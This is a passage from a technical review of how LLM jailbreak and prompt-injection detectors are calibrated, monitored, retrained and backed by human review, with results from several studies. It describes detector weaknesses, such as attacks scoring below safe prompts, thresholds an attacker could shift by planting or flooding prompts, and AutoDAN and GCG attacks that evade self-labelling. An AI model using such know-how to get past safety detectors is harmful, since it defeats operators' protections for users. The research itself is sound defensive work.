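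Resetting the threshold can also lower detection, as it did for GradSafe on Mistral. To notice such a loss, the operator needs recent examples of attacks as well as safe prompts.

### Attacks hidden in the calibration set

It is tempting to skip the labelling and set the threshold on ordinary traffic, since most of it is safe. But if a share *c* of that traffic consists of attacks, a threshold that flags a share *α* of it satisfies

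*α* = (1 − *c*) × FPR + *c* × TPR

If a threshold flags a fraction *α* of all prompts and a fraction *c* of all prompts are attacks, the detection rate cannot exceed *α*/*c*. For example, if 3% of prompts are attacks and the threshold flags 1% of all prompts, it catches at most a third of the attacks, however good the detector is.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) covers this problem on nine tabular and image datasets. The remedy is to label only the highest-scoring items in the calibration set and remove any that are outliers, which correspond to attacks here. The next table gives averages for the six image datasets, with 3% outliers in the calibration set and a 1% target. Detection is relative to using the contaminated set uncleaned.

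| Calibration set | Realised FPR | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated set, unchanged | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.55 |
| 50 highest scores checked, outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| Highest 3% removed without checking | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Safe items among 50 chosen at random | 0% | 0 |

Checking 50 items recovered almost all of the lost detection. Removing the highest scores without checking them also removed safe items, which made the threshold too low and nearly tripled the false-positive rate. The threshold set from the small random sample detected nothing because a conformal threshold with a 1% false-positive limit requires at least 99 safe items.

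Bashari and colleagues assume that outliers usually score higher than safe items and that nobody has planted them to influence the threshold. Neither assumption is certain to hold for prompts. ProtectAI-v2 often scored indirect injections below safe documents, and attacks of that kind hidden in the data used to set the threshold would lower it and cause more false alarms. An attacker could also send many obviously harmful prompts to raise the threshold.

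### Recognising a new source of attacks

The usual conformal guarantee requires calibration prompts and new prompts to come from the same source. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use conformal methods with several sources to detect when that has stopped being true. Their monitor, Persist-3, examines a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm if no known attack method explains the recent ones. It works as follows:

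1. For each known method *k*, the monitor compresses the hidden states of example attacks to at most 32 numbers and records their average and spread.
2. It measures how far a new prompt is from each method's examples, allowing for their spread.
3. It converts each distance into a p-value, *p*ₖ = (1 + the number of calibration attacks at least as far away) / (*n*ₖ + 1), where *n*ₖ is the number of calibration attacks for that method. With 99 calibration attacks, four of them at least as far away, *p*ₖ is 0.05.
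4. It averages −ln *p*ₖ over the last ten prompts. The average is high if the prompts do not look like method *k*.
5. It takes the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the best-fitting known method, and raises an alarm if this value reaches a threshold τ for three prompts in a row.

The lowest average is the right one to use because prompts from one known method will look unlike prompts from all the others, so an alarm based on any single mismatch would go off constantly.

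The guarantee assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one method at a time, and that the operator fixed every setting before the stream began. Once the last 12 prompts all come from the same known method, the chance of an alarm at a given moment is at most

exp(−22 × (τ − *μ*)² / ln(*n* + 1)²)

if τ is above *μ*, the average of −ln *p* for that method's own prompts. This average is about 1 when the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration attacks and τ set 2 above *μ*, the limit is 1.6%. It applies to one moment, so it doesn't cap the chance of an alarm somewhere in a long stream.

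Qian and colleagues tested the monitor with eleven attack methods on four language models, leaving out one method at a time. They chose τ using only known methods. Persist-3 raised no alarms in 1,835 streams that each contained a single known method, and it raised an alarm in 0.6% of streams that switched between two known methods. It detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen method (95% confidence interval 33.5% to 62.7%). A competing detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8% and also raised no false alarms in the single-method streams. Both detection rates come from streams of 1,000 prompts that switched halfway through.

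Most of the missed methods resembled a known one. Methods further from their nearest known neighbour were detected more often, with a correlation of 0.98 between distance and detection rate.

The streams contained no safe prompts, so these false alarms are not false positives in the usual sense. Before using the monitor, an operator would need another detector to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, and that detector may miss the new attacks the monitor is meant to find.

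The monitor can trigger stricter treatment of prompts, but it does not repair the detector's ranking or threshold. Qian and colleagues replayed streams of prompts and sent every prompt after an alarm to a further check. On Llama-2, adding the monitor to MTK raised the share of successful attacks stopped from 39.7% to 47.1%, and adding it to Prompt Guard 2 raised the share from 30.4% to 37.4%. These figures assume that the further check always prevents a harmful reply. For every 100 extra prompts checked, the monitor stopped about seven more successful attacks with MTK and five with Prompt Guard 2.

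### Retraining as attacks change

Retraining can improve the ranking itself. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tests retraining over time, using 19,650 safe prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks dated between February and December 2023. The safe prompts came from WildChat. Most of the jailbreaks were based on 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreak templates. The researchers drew ten templates a day, favouring those with many votes or rapidly gaining them, and inserted a different harmful request into each.

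Researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of labelled data. When they left the model unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. In another version, the model labelled each week's prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it on all the data so far. The table compares detection rates at the same false-positive rate over the test period.

| Training | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 0.1% FPR |
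|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining, the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the previous week's detector to label nearly all of them correctly. The small number of templates may have helped, since many later prompts reused earlier ones. A retrained detector also needs a new threshold, and these comparisons do not test whether a threshold chosen in advance would have worked.

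The method depends on good initial labels. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of labels instead of a month, retraining on the detector's own labels gave 97.5% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly worse than not retraining. Keeping only the half of each week's data that the detector was least sure about also made it slightly worse than the unchanged detector.

Self-labelling failed on attacks unlike any in the data. The retrained detector caught 9% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of GCG prompts, which end in nonsensical suffixes. If the detector labels such attacks as safe, retraining on those labels teaches it to keep missing them.

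Piet and colleagues therefore added a second system, active monitoring. It takes each prompt that produced a harmful reply, separates the jailbreak from the request, and inserts ten other harmful requests into the jailbreak. If the new replies cover at least five types of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 40% of all AutoDAN prompts and 59% of all GCG prompts. On the main dataset, it caught 81.5% of the jailbreaks with a 1% false-positive rate. Each suspicious prompt requires at least ten more replies from a language model, so the researchers suggest using the system to find new attacks for human analysts.

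### Passing doubtful cases to a second check

A detector can also abstain, leaving the hardest decisions to someone else. Hu ranked each model's verdicts by confidence, removed the least confident ones as if a human had taken them over, and measured the error rate on the rest.

| Model | Errors with no review | Errors after a fifth go to review | Errors after half go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
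| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

These rates cover only the verdicts that remain automatic. The average error rate fell from 26% to 15% when half of the items went to review. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the error rate over all items would be about 8%, compared with 13% if they reviewed a random half.

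The gain from reviewing the least confident verdicts depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five smaller models but benefited least from review. Temperature scaling would not help, because it does not change which verdicts are the least confident. Confident mistakes, such as the missed injections in Biswas's tests, are not reviewed.

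Few services could have people read half of their traffic. A larger classifier can do the second check instead, as in Anthropic's two-stage system.

### The repairs compared

| Repair | Labels needed | What it can mend | What it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | none | a default threshold biased towards one answer | the ranking | lower calibration error for two of six guard models on benchmarks with safe prompts |
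| Temperature scaling | about 100, safe and unsafe | scores that are too extreme | the ranking and all verdicts at 0.5 | calibration error 2.8 to 6 times lower within the same benchmarks |
| Checking the highest calibration scores | about 50 | a threshold raised by hidden attacks | the ranking | nearly all lost detection recovered, on images |
| New threshold from local safe prompts | about 300 for a 5% budget, 1,500 for 1% | the false-positive rate | the ranking | about 5% false positives on ToxicChat, but fewer attacks caught |
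| Multi-source monitor | known attacks, sorted by method | unnoticed new attack methods | the detector's own errors | 45.8% of unseen methods detected |
| Weekly retraining | one month of traffic | a ranking that worsens slowly | sudden new attacks | detection up from 95.8% to 99.7% at a 0.1% FPR |
| Active monitoring | none | jailbreaks the detector has never seen | attacks that produce no harmful reply | 40% of AutoDAN and 59% of GCG prompts caught |
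| Human review | a verdict on every doubtful item | errors made with low confidence | confident errors | remaining errors down from 26% to 15% with half reviewed |
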